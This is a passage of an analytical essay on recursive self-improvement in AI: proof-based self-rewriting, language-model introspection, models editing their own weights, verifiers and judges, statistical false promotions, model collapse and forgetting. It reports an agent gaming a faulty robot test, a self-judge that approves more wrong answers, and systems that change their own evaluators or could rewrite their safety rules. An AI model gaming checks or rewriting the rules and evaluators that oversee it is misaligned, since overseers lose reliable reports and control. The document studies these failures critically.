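Here $\varphi_e$ is the function that program $e$ computes, and $\simeq$ means that two programs give the same outputs for the same inputs. In effect, a programmer can write any program as if it already had a copy of its own text. If $f(x)$ is a program that prints $x$, then $e$ prints itself. If $f(x)$ simulates program $x$ for at most $T$ steps, then $e$ simulates itself, which a textbook by Nigel Cutland calls "introspection".

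Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can access its own complete text with little overhead. But a program that only prints itself has a perfect description of itself and does nothing else with it. Exact self-simulation is also a poor way for a system to predict its own behavior, because simulating $T$ steps of a program takes at least as long as running them. A useful self-model has to be shorter than the system it describes and still predict what matters, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

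### Proving that a rewrite will help

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, first proposed in 2003, is the strictest design for a program that uses knowledge of itself to improve. One part of its software solves problems, while another searches for proofs. The machine holds a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its initial state, its environment and the rewards it can receive. Its utility at time $t$ is the total reward it expects over the rest of its life:

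$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

The machine rewrites itself only after proving that

$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep searching})$$

A machine that expects to sort a million lists might find a routine that provably gives the same results in half the steps. Before switching, it must also prove that the switch saves more time than it takes, and that waiting for a better routine wouldn't be more useful. Because the value of waiting includes every rewrite the machine might find later, Schmidhuber could prove that any rewrite it makes is the best choice available, given its axioms. The machine may also replace its proof searcher, which lets it improve how it finds rewrites.

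Such proofs are feasible for a sorting routine but rarely for anything an AI company would want to change. Nobody has axioms that predict what customers will ask next year, or how a network with billions of weights will behave after another month of training. If the axioms are wrong, the machine can also prove that a harmful change is beneficial. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described another difficulty in 2013, which arises when the successor will also act on proofs. To trust it completely, the machine would have to prove that everything its own proof system proves is true, and by Löb's theorem no consistent system of the relevant kind can do that. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore replaces proofs with tests.

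Even a machine with perfect axioms could not judge every change. Suppose a procedure could decide whether any given program meets some standard of performance, ignoring speed. For any program $P$, write a successor that first runs $P$ and then behaves like a program known to meet the standard. The successor meets the standard if $P$ finishes, but fails if $P$ runs forever, because it never produces anything. The procedure would therefore reveal whether $P$ finishes, but Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. Zhang and colleagues derive the same conclusion from Rice's theorem, a general result about what programs can decide about other programs.

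This rules out a method that judges every possible change correctly, but many particular changes are easy to judge. A time limit also avoids the problem, because a test that runs each candidate for an hour always gives a result, though only about that hour. Human engineers can't judge every possible change correctly either, and they still improve their programs.

### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues propose that self-improving AI has its own version of von Neumann's threshold. A system past the threshold can do four things:

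1. *Self-modelling:* it builds an internal model of its own computing process.
2. *Self-simulation:* it runs the model on imagined inputs to predict its own behaviour.
3. *Self-evaluation:* it compares these predictions with what happens.
4. *Self-modification:* it changes its own operation to reduce the differences.

Taken literally, a system could do the last of these by becoming more predictable instead of better. The formal version avoids this by adding an evaluator that can score the program's behaviour. The program reads its own text $e$, simulates itself for up to $T$ steps ($f_T$), evaluates the result ($V$) and writes a modified text ($M$), which runs next:

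$$e' = M(V(f_T(e)))$$

The paper's claims about this program and about language models have very different support.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| An introspective program can turn itself into any other program | Theorem, with no limit on time |
| A self-contained program that can work out any edit to itself must hold a description of itself | Theorem |
| No procedure can always tell whether a change is an improvement | Theorem |
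| Self-improvement runs down below a critical level of self-modelling and can continue above it | Conjecture |
| Current language models have not been shown to reach that level | Assessment of published experiments |

The theorem in the first row is weaker than it sounds. Its proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that goes through all possible texts until it reaches the right one. There are about $7 \times 10^{240}$ texts of just 100 bytes, so such a system can express most programs but can't reach them in practice.

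The theorem about self-description requires that the system receive none of its own text from outside, compute its own changes, and be able to work out any edit to any part of itself. One such edit is to change nothing, which requires the system to write out its entire text. A finite text can't contain a complete copy of itself as a smaller part, so the system has to store a compact description and expand it, as von Neumann's machine does.

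These conditions exclude most systems anyone would build. An agent that opens its own program file receives its text from the operating system, so it isn't self-contained in this sense. Zhang and colleagues regard such help as a loss of autonomy, but reading a file doesn't require a person to decide anything. A system could also improve a great deal without being able to edit every part of itself. Above all, the proof shows only that the system needs a description and something to expand it, not that the system must simulate itself or understand what it reads.

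*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes AERA, an older control system deliberately designed without complete self-modification. AERA starts from a small amount of human-written code and builds models of its surroundings and of itself. The self-model helps it predict its own reactions and decide which goals to drop when computing power runs short. The part that manages its motivations is closed to rewriting so that AERA can't remove its designers' constraints. A prototype learned to take part in spoken and visual dialogue by watching people, which is modest evidence that a partial self-model can be useful in a system that can't rewrite everything.

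The closed part is also consistent with a corollary that Zhang and colleagues draw from their first theorem. If a program can eventually rewrite all of its own text, it can rewrite any safety rule in that text and the evaluator that enforces the rule. A guaranteed limit would have to be outside the part the program can change.

### Improvement without a self-model

Natural selection is a counterexample to the claim that lasting improvement requires introspection. Animals with brains descend from single-celled organisms that had no model of how they worked. Organisms do carry a description that they copy and follow, which supports von Neumann's point about reproduction but not the extra requirement of self-simulation.

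Zhang and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the system to compute its own changes. They describe blind mutation as von Neumann's "degenerative" regime, but that contradicts their own account of his machine, in which random errors in an inherited description allow Darwinian evolution. The lack of reproduction and selection makes errors merely destructive, whether or not anyone directed the changes.

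An AI agent could improve itself without understanding its own code, as long as it had access to that code. It could copy the code, make random changes and keep the versions that scored best. AutoML-Zero showed that random changes selected by score can rediscover backpropagation, although the search program was not changing itself. A species doesn't improve itself in this sense, because selection acts on a population and the environment determines what survives.

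A self-model mainly affects which improvements a system can find in a reasonable time. If one of 1,000 components is faulty and each test of a repair takes an hour, trying components in random order takes about 500 hours on average. A system that understands itself well enough to rule out half of the remaining suspects with each test needs about ten hours. The advantage grows when a useful change has to alter several components at once, because there are far more combinations to test. Evolution could manage without such knowledge because it had enormous populations and billions of years.

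The knowledge also doesn't have to be inside the system that changes. Engineers have improved language models for years using their own understanding of how training works, and one AI system could do the same for another. So a self-model is probably not necessary in principle, but a system that has to improve itself with few tests and no outside expert would be at a serious disadvantage without one.

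### What language models know about themselves

Current models have some self-knowledge, though researchers disagree about how much of it comes from introspection. According to the review by Zhang and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models are better at judging whether their own answers are right. In 2025, Ferrando and colleagues found internal features that distinguish people and things a model can recall facts about from those it can't. Altering these features made the model more or less likely to make up facts.

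A model that says "I'm not sure" may be repeating what people write in similar situations. Siyuan Song and colleagues therefore suggest that a model introspects only if it learns about its own state more reliably, or with less computation, than an outside observer could. In one of their studies, models could estimate the setting that controls how random their word choices were, but they were no better at estimating it for themselves than for another model. In another, covering 21 models, a model's statements about grammar predicted its own internal probabilities no better than they predicted those of similar models.

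Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained a second model to make the same predictions from records of the first model's behaviour. On simpler tasks, the first model predicted itself better than the second model did, although the second had seen the same kind of evidence. This suggests that the first model used information about itself that its past answers didn't reveal. The advantage did not extend to more complex tasks.

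Experiments that change a model's internal activity give more direct evidence. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produced in a model, added this pattern while the model was doing something else, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models he tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. When a model named the concept before writing anything about it, it couldn't have identified the concept by reading its own answer. But the ability depended heavily on how he worded the question and on where and how strongly he added the pattern. Zhang and colleagues also cite work by Fonseca Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect such injections and found that the models still failed to resist their influence.

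In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a shared internal workspace, which they call the "J-space". The idea resembles global workspace theory, an account of the human mind in which specialised processes share information by broadcasting it. Zhang and colleagues report that the model uses this space to monitor itself, recognise risks without mentioning them and reason through several steps before answering.

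A shared workspace would let one process act on what another had found, but it is much less clear that it would help a model redesign itself. A model could know what it is thinking about without knowing which weights produce the thought, just as people can report their worries without being able to locate the synapses involved. Li and colleagues found that models could monitor only a small part of their internal activity.

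Zhang and colleagues call these abilities "quasi-introspection". They give structural reasons to doubt that models have complete introspection. For example, a model can't read its own weights while it runs, and the weights wouldn't fit in its context. If each of 27 billion weights took one token (a word or part of a word), a million-token context would hold less than 0.004% of them. But a model with the right tools can measure its weights without reading them all as text.

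### A large model edits a small one

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described such an experiment in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They asked GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 800 million weights that often got stuck repeating itself. Astra could examine and change the weights through a Python program, and could run the small model on practice problems up to 50 times. Astra did not use gradients, which ordinary training calculates to work out how to adjust each weight.

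IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* reports that Astra traced the repetition to a pattern that layers 15 and 19 were adding to the network's internal signals. Astra weakened this pattern by changing 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to Inc. Russia.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems | 7.9% | 48.1% |
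| GSM8K, school word problems | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, a test of following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics answers cut off at the length limit | 93% | 33.1% |

The share of answers cut off fell by about 60 percentage points, while the MATH-500 score rose by about 40. Letting the model finish its answers could therefore account for the whole gain. Takehi and colleagues also tried Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely repeats itself, and its score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%. According to IT之家, they concluded that the method can remove obstacles to abilities a model already has but won't necessarily create new ones.

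Astra did create something new in another experiment, where it wrote the weights of small networks that played simple games. It also identified which game some existing networks played, such as Pong or Pac-Man, from their weights alone. A strong model can therefore understand small networks well enough to build them, but this is weak evidence about whether it could understand a network as large as itself. Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* notes that the team published complete logs, so other researchers can examine how Astra did this.

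### A model edits itself

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model could do this to itself, a question the MIT team had left for later. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a Python program for reading and changing a copy of its weights. The program blocked gradients and all other training tools. The model could run itself up to 20 times in a session, for example to compare the edited and original versions on the same problems.

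In the session that the paper follows most closely, 80.5% of the practice answers hit a limit of 4,096 tokens, but 96% of the finished answers were right. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound and that it was failing to stop. It compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers and tried to remove the difference from a late layer, which made its results worse. After several failures it moved to layer 8, averaged 20 answers of each kind, and took the direction $u$ from one average to the other. It then changed the two matrices through which that layer writes its output:

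$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

A matrix that had been adding 10 units of activity along $u$ now added 9.5, and its output at right angles to $u$ didn't change. With the full limit of 16,384 tokens, accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a small but statistically significant gain.

Fan and colleagues then added a check on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit its edit. In eight sessions with this check, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%, or about 32 more of the 490 problems. Another gained 4.0 points, and The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the third gained a statistically insignificant 0.5.

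The paper says that the model in use "only gets better" over the eight sessions, but the gains did not accumulate. Every session began with the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. If the sessions were independent, three different gains would come in rising order by chance one time in six. No edited model ran a later session, so the experiment tested self-improvement but not recursive self-improvement.

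For its best edit, the model just added 0.5 to one setting throughout its linear-attention layers, which keep a running summary of the text. The setting affects how quickly earlier text fades from the summary, so the change probably made it fade sooner, which could help break a loop. This was a useful find, but it was closer to adjusting a setting across the whole network than to redesigning a mechanism the model understood.

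### Repairing a damaged copy

The repair experiment is a clearer test of diagnosis because Fan and colleagues knew where the damage was. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix, in layer 30 of 64, with random numbers about 200 times as spread out as the originals. The damaged copy solved none of the test problems. They told the undamaged model only that some values in a copy of it were corrupt.

The model first looked for the fault in the early layers and made several unsuccessful edits. It then compared the largest weight in each of many matrices with that matrix's typical weight, and found one in layer 30 that was 1,397 times the typical size. No other matrix it checked had a ratio above about 162. It capped extreme values in that matrix and 19 others, which raised accuracy on 200 new problems from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original model. Capping values in the damaged matrix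 alone would have raised accuracy to 55.0%, so the other 19 changes lowered accuracy overall.

The repair also restored most of the copy's performance on images, although the model had tested it only on written mathematics. Accuracy across six sets of image problems rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, which is 83% of the original model's score. This shows that the model had corrected the cause of the failure rather than just fitting its edit to the practice problems.

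"Self-repair" is a generous term, because a healthy model did the reasoning and the fault was in a separate copy. The fault was also easy to spot once the model compared the right numbers. A subtler fault, spread across many layers, would be a much harder test of whether the model understands its own workings.

### Whether the self-knowledge made the difference

Smaller versions of the same model did badly at both tasks. The version with 2 billion weights made no edit. Those with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to their own weights, and the 9-billion version submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to rewrite oneself emerges with scale. The repair results support this better than the self-editing results, because the 27-billion version also withdrew its edit when editing its own weights with the same token limit as the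 others. It succeeded in a later session with shorter answers, which left time for more tests. Four sizes of one model family are also too few to establish a threshold.

Fan and colleagues observe that scale improved "the experiment around the edit rather than the edit itself". Almost all of the 2-billion-parameter version's code failed. The 4- and 9-billion versions could change their weights and test the edits, but they chose poor tests or ignored the results. This supports the part of the introspection conjecture about self-evaluation. It gives weaker support to the claim that a system needs privileged access to itself, because the model studied its weights and activity through tools that would have worked just as well on another model, as Astra's did.

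A better experiment would have one model edit both itself and an equally capable model with similar faults, using the same tools and time for each. If it improved itself more, the extra improvement would be partly due to its inside knowledge. By 26 November 2026, The Rio Times had found no independent replication of even the original result.

Neither weight-editing study shows cognitive evolution. The edits improved performance and slightly changed the flow of information, but nobody examined whether the models had gained new units or could learn anything different afterwards. The edits might have affected learning, because in the self-training loop a group of eight attempts teaches the model something only if at least one succeeds. If every problem were equally hard, Qwen3.5-0.8B would have had a success in about 48% of groups before Astra's edit and in more than 99% after it. Training the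 original and edited versions on the same new material would show whether the edit changed what the model could learn.

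## A reliable test of whether a change is an improvement

The 27-billion-weight model edited itself in eight sessions that had a final check, and it withdrew its edit in five of them. A system that can't tell good changes from bad ones will keep both, so every self-improving loop needs a verifier. No verifier can judge every change correctly, because that problem is undecidable, but some are much more reliable than others.

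### Five kinds of verifier

The table lists the main kinds, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Verifier | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Lean checks every step of a proof | The formal statement may not say what people meant |
| Running code | A program must pass a set of tests | The tests cover only some cases |
| Measured outcomes | A robot either puts the jar on the shelf or doesn't | Measurements are slow and vary by chance |
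| Human judgement | An engineer reviews a design | People are slow, disagree and can be misled |
| A model's own opinion | A model rates its own answer | The model may share the mistakes it should catch |

In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank four kinds of test: formal proof, running code, learned judges (such as a second language model), and internal signals such as a model's confidence. They find that demonstrated self-improvement gets weaker in the same order, though they call this a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law". FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which both score programs by running them, are near the top. Systems that write research papers and review their own work have demonstrated much less improvement.

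The pattern may have other causes. Mathematics and programming have the strongest verifiers, but they are also subjects in which a model can make thousands of attempts with few resources. The positions of the middle rows are debatable too, because Chen and colleagues don't rank human judgement, and a careful expert can be a better guide than a badly chosen measurement.

### When checking is easier than generating

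The gap between generating and checking is how much better a system is at recognising right answers than at producing them. If the gap is large, the system can make many attempts, keep those it recognises as right and learn from them. The two 300-digit primes in the earlier example are hard to find from their product, but multiplying them to check takes an instant.

Checking an answer tends to be easier than generating one when the answer includes the evidence for it and the standard is explicit, but it can be just as hard when the claim is that no better answer exists. A chess player, for example, usually has to search as deeply to confirm that a move is the best as to find it. A subtle fault in a long program can also take longer to find than the program took to write.

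How much a checker helps depends on how many of the answers are right to begin with. If a share $p$ of the answers is right, and the checker accepts a share $T$ of the right ones and $F$ of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{pT}{pT+(1-p)F}$$

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 20% of a model's answers are right, 82% of the accepted answers will be right. If only one answer in a thousand is right, fewer than 2% of the accepted answers will be right. A checker that works well on familiar problems can therefore be nearly useless on hard ones, where a self-improving system most needs it.

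### Models that revise their own answers

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested whether models could correct their own answers without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of school word problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after it reviewed its answers once, and to 89.0% after a second review. Some earlier studies had reported gains because researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which kept it from changing answers that were already right.

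Training has since made models better at correcting their own answers. In 2024 Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to teach a model to revise its answers to competition mathematics problems. Revision lowered the model's accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4% before this training, but raised it from 60.0% to 64.4% afterward. Reasoning models now check and correct themselves within a single long answer, so Huang's result no longer describes the best systems well.

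But the models learned this skill from problems with known answers, so their training still relied on an outside verifier. It is less clear how well the skill extends to questions whose answers nobody can check. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which models from three companies criticised and rewrote their own work for ten rounds with no outside feedback. A measure of how much each revision changed the content fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had. A single outside check in the third round got them making progress again.

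### A judge that accepted more wrong answers

Chen, Zhu and Zheng distinguish the development signal, which a loop uses to choose its changes, from an audit, which tests the result separately. Their October 2026 paper begins with two studies in which the development signal and the audit gave conflicting results.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 4 billion weights answered school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training made the answers the model had accepted more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Zhou kept a hidden set of correct answers, which the training did not use.

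The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the hidden accuracy stayed at about 20%. By the formula above, an accepted answer had about a 28% chance of being right before training and about a 21% chance afterwards, which is hardly better than an answer picked without a judge. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the judge became no more lenient and accuracy rose by about three points.

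Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without writing out its reasoning. When models could reason step by step, they got 76 to 88% of the problems right, and the judge's pass rate exceeded their accuracy by only 9 to 13 points. This gap can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so it stays small on easy problems, where models are more accurate, but can be large on hard ones.

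Adding judges didn't solve the problem. Zhou asked models from three different families to judge the answers, and all three still accepted 55% of the wrong ones, apparently because they tended to accept the same kinds of mistake. But making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1.2%. This also kept the judge reliable during training.

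A judge that has to solve each problem itself can reliably approve only answers it could have produced, so it loses the advantage of checking being easier than generating. That remedy would therefore do little to help a system solve problems it can't already solve.

### Robot changes that passed their tests

In the other study, *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) let coding agents rewrite a simulated household robot's skills for 123 rounds. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which took about fifteen steps. Each proposed change had to fix a recorded failure and then be tested against the old version in new scenes and on a task the agent never saw. Changes kept passing, but the robot never completed the fridge task.

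The tests were partly wrong. One test counted an object as reachable if it was inside a sphere around the base of the robot's arm. The agent learned to park the robot with the object right at the sphere's edge, hundreds of times within a millimetre of it, and the arm then failed to grasp the object. Wang notes that this wasn't deliberate cheating, since the agent did exactly what the test rewarded.

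Chance also affected the decisions. When Wang repeated trials in which the old and new versions had different results, nearly half of the differences disappeared. In about two dozen cases, the old version already did so well in the new scenes that the rule required no improvement there, so a change could pass by fixing the failures the agent had already studied.

Even a real improvement could make almost no difference to the whole task. Suppose the robot has a 5% chance of getting as far as the grasp, and a 5% chance of finishing everything after it. Raising the success rate of the grasp from 40% to 80% then raises the success rate of the task by

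$$0.05 \times 0.40 \times 0.05 = 0.001$$

or a tenth of a percentage point. A test of the whole task would need thousands of attempts to detect that, while a test of the grasp alone would show a large gain. Both results would be correct.

Improving the test helped the agent, while increasing its reasoning effort made no visible difference. The condiments began out of sight, and the robot at first mistook other objects for them. The agent tried to improve how it ranked the objects. After people corrected the test to report that no camera could see the target, the agent requested a model for choosing viewpoints, fixed a fault in the model it received, and wrote a skill for looking around.

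Wang's account describes one long run without a control group, so it can't establish how much each problem mattered. It does show why software is an easier place to begin, because a failed software test often reveals its cause and running it again takes almost no effort. *ENPIRE*, an NVIDIA project with real robots, builds automatic resetting and checking into its loop to make physical tests easier to repeat. Wang reports that it reached near-perfect success on tasks that require dexterity, though these differ from a fifteen-step household job.

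### How luck can look like improvement

A loop can also go wrong with a test that measures exactly the right thing. Suppose an agent succeeds at 50% of tasks, and it tries 100 changes that make no difference at all. It tests each changed version on 100 tasks. The standard deviation of each score, which measures how far it typically strays from 50%, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

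or five percentage points. The best of 100 independent scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 62%. The agent seems to have gained 12 points and has gained nothing.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that if the agent accepts every change that beats the best score so far, it will accept about four out of 100 useless changes. Its record would then look like a series of improvements, each building on the last. The calculation is less exact for real loops, because changed versions of one agent tend to pass and fail the same tasks, which reduces the differences due to luck.

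The simplest remedy is to test the winner on new tasks. On 100 of them, it will score 50% on average. A larger test also helps. With 10,000 tasks per change, the best of the 100 useless changes would score only about 51%.

An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and averaging several attempts reduces that variation. Averaging doesn't help if the chosen tasks happen to suit one version, and only testing on more tasks can correct that. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also cite a project called Athanor, which retested 23 of its best candidates. In 19 cases the first score was higher than the average of the later ones, as one would expect if luck had helped to select them.

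### Using the same test many times

A loop that runs for hundreds of rounds eventually runs out of fresh tasks and has to reuse some. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways in which this reuse produces false promotions, which are accepted changes that bring no real improvement. The system picks the luckiest of several candidates in each round. It makes so many comparisons that some will be misleading. It also uses earlier scores to design later candidates, which can therefore become suited to the reused tasks in particular.

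Standard statistical corrections handle the first two, but they assume that nobody used the test results to design the candidates. Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, therefore hides the scores and tells the system only whether each change was accepted. The system's next proposals can then depend on the test only through that list of decisions. REUSE counts every list that could have occurred and makes the test strict enough to cover them all.

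If each round has $K$ candidates, the number of possible histories before round $t$ with $p$ accepted changes is

$$\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$$

With eight candidates a round and two changes already accepted, there are 2,304 such histories before the tenth round. Suppose the old and new versions get different results on 200 of 2,000 tasks. To keep the chance of any false promotion in the whole run below 5%, REUSE would require the new version to win more than 140 of those 200, whereas an ordinary test of a single change would require 113. The requirement gets stricter as the run continues, so REUSE may reject small but real improvements.

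Sun and colleagues tested the method on one task, improving a program that predicts forest type from map data. A language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and the researchers repeated the process 30 times. They used 50,000 separate examples to estimate which accepted changes had really helped. The table gives results for a reused test of 2,000 examples.

| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Real gain in accuracy |
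|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best candidate if it beats the current version | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Apply an ordinary 5% test to each change | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Divide the 5% equally among all possible comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

Under the worst rule in the experiment, 20.7% of accepted changes were not real improvements. REUSE accepted no false improvements, but its final programs were no better than those from the first rule in the table, which just kept the best candidate. The false improvements were apparently mostly harmless here, so the benefit of REUSE was a reliable record of which changes had worked. That record would matter more in a system where a bad change could do lasting damage or mislead the next round.

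REUSE also can't establish whether the test is worth passing. With Wang's faulty sphere, it could have approved, with high confidence, changes that made the robot better at parking on the edge.

### When models train on their own writing

A system can also deteriorate because it has no verifier for its training data. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models lose information when each generation trains on text produced by the previous one, a process called model collapse. They began with a small model trained on Wikipedia articles. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

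When each model trains on text written by its predecessor, rare topics disappear first. Suppose 1% of a model's texts mention an unusual disease, and the next model trains on 100 of those texts. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. In that case, the next model never learns of the disease and can't pass it on. Errors can also spread, because each model trains on its predecessor's mistakes.

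The severity depends on whether the original data is kept. In Shumailov's experiments, models deteriorated only slightly when every generation's training included 10% of the original data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that, in a simple mathematical model, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations when new data replaced the old. When each generation instead trained on all the data so far, the error never exceeded $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.64) times that of the first generation.

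Synthetic data may still do harm in a mixture. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which even a tiny fraction of synthetic data could stop larger training sets from improving a model. Both results can be true, since a model may stop improving without getting steadily worse.

Filtering is the other main protection. The self-training loop can avoid collapse because a checker marks the model's attempts before the model learns from them. The filter has to be sound, and Zhou's judge would have let most of the errors through. Even a perfect filter for correctness can't preserve variety, because a thousand nearly identical solutions may all be right, so a system may also need to select for differences. According to Chen and colleagues, nobody has established how much outside information such a loop needs to stay healthy.

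### New concepts and new standards

All these remedies assume that the standard itself is right. Cognitive evolution makes that harder to assume, because new concepts can change what counts as a good answer. For example, a loop that accepted only higher scores would have rejected the reorganisation behind the French-speaking child's "un de mouchoir".

A fixed verifier makes scores from different rounds comparable and prevents the system from appearing to improve by lowering the standard. But it risks what Chen and colleagues call "frame lock-in", in which a system keeps improving by a standard that is no longer worth meeting. The loop's own measurements won't reveal this. In one study they cite, agents investigating simulated physics reached the right answer, and so would have scored full marks on a test of the answer alone, while defending a mechanism that their own data contradicted.

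A verifier that changes with the system can keep up as the answers improve. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the model that solves the problems. The judge learns from some answers that are worse than the solver's usual ones and some that are better than the solver can write in a single attempt. The system improved through all ten rounds, while two earlier methods peaked in the second. It gained 9.47 points on problems with checkable answers and 11.23 on those without. The first gain is stronger evidence, because scores on problems without checkable answers depend on someone's idea of a good answer.

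A verifier that changes can drift from its original standard. If a school lowers its pass mark every year, more pupils will pass even if none has learned more. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that 14 of the 90 studies they examined let a system change its own evaluator, scoring guide or tests, and eight of those 14 reported no fixed external reference for the changes.

A fixed reference reduces drift but may not remove it. The Red Queen Gödel Machine checks each new grader against objective or human judgements before using it. But its own grader also helped score its final mathematical proofs. Without that grader, the evolved system lost its apparent lead, scoring 4.03 against 4.08 for a human-designed system.

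A sensible compromise is to let the standard change, as long as the new one agrees with the old on cases that are already well understood. Einstein's theory of relativity relates to Newton's theory in a similar way. It gives almost the same predictions at everyday speeds, where Newton's theory had passed many tests, and different ones at speeds close to that of light. But the old judgements may be wrong, and a system forced to agree with them could never correct them.

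When the old and new standards conflict, neither is enough on its own to judge whether the change is an improvement. Successful predictions can help, and so can the test of range, because a system with better concepts should learn some unfamiliar subjects faster than its earlier version. People would still have to decide which subjects matter and what counts as having learned them. Leaving those decisions to current models would be risky. Chen and colleagues report that twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic about which of 1,099 research proposals were sound.

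## Lasting memory and a supply of new problems

A system that has found a good change must also keep it, or later rounds can't build on it. Suppose a system learns ten new skills in every round but forgets a tenth of what it knew before. After round $n$ it has

$$K_n = 0.9K_{n-1} + 10$$

skills. If it starts with none, this number approaches 100 and never passes it, because a system with 100 skills would forget ten for every ten it learned. If it forgot only 1% a round, the limit would be 1,000. Forgetting can therefore end progress even when learning never slows down. A system that forgets nothing can still stop improving if it runs out of new problems.

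### How new learning overwrites old

Neural networks often lose old abilities when they train only on new material, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 with a small network that learned sums involving 1, then lost them while learning sums involving 2.

Forgetting happens because different pieces of knowledge share the same weights. Suppose a tiny network computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with both weights equal to 1. It gives the right answer, 2, to an old example with inputs (1, 1). A new example has inputs (1, 0) and a correct answer of 3. Only $w_1$ affects the output here, so training raises $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ unchanged. The network now gives 4 for the old example. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both examples right, but training on the new example alone could not reach them.

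Training on old and new examples together would find that solution. A company that still has its old data can do this, though it takes more computing power as the data accumulate. An agent that learns during use may not have access to the data it was trained on. Most developers keep the weights fixed during use, which prevents forgetting but also prevents the system from learning.

### Notes and skills outside the model

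The simplest remedy is to use the scaffold to store what the system learns. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists plain text files, searchable records and databases as options. Adding a file doesn't change the weights, but the system has to find the right file later and fit it into the model's context, and the model has to use it well.

A skill saved as a program avoids some of these difficulties, because a computer can run it without a model to interpret it. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs for a simulated two-armed robot working at cluttered tables. Once a program passed a test on new table layouts, the researchers froze it. The frozen programs they tested for reuse succeeded in 148 of 150 further trials without a language model. The method worked for four of the seven tasks, and 18 attempts at the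 other three failed.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the gains build on one another. In all eight controlled comparisons, a session that started from the previous version of a program produced a better program than one that started from scratch. When both sides could keep the best of several attempts, the advantage shrank to five wins against three. Most of the successes also didn't depend on inheriting earlier work, since five of the seven frozen programs were first drafts that had needed no repair.

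EmbodiedEvo, a concurrent system, used GPT-6 Astra. A coding agent practised each robot task in a single scene and saved skills and lessons in files. With these files, Astra's success rate in new scenes rose from 8.5% to 30.2%. The same files raised the scores of two other models by 8.9 and 5.5 points. Knowledge stored in one model's weights would have been much harder to transfer to another model.

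### Lessons that a model writes for itself

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, put new knowledge into the weights with a method called SEAL. The model doesn't edit its weights directly, as Qwen3.5-27B did, but writes the material for its own training. Zweiger and colleagues compare this to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. One round has four steps:

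1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit.
2. A standard training procedure adjusts a small set of added weights, using the passage and the self-edit.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The model trains on the self-edits that led to the best answers, so it learns to write more like them.

They tested this on encyclopedia passages with a model with 7 billion weights. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly after training on one passage or on 200 passages together.

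| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the original model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
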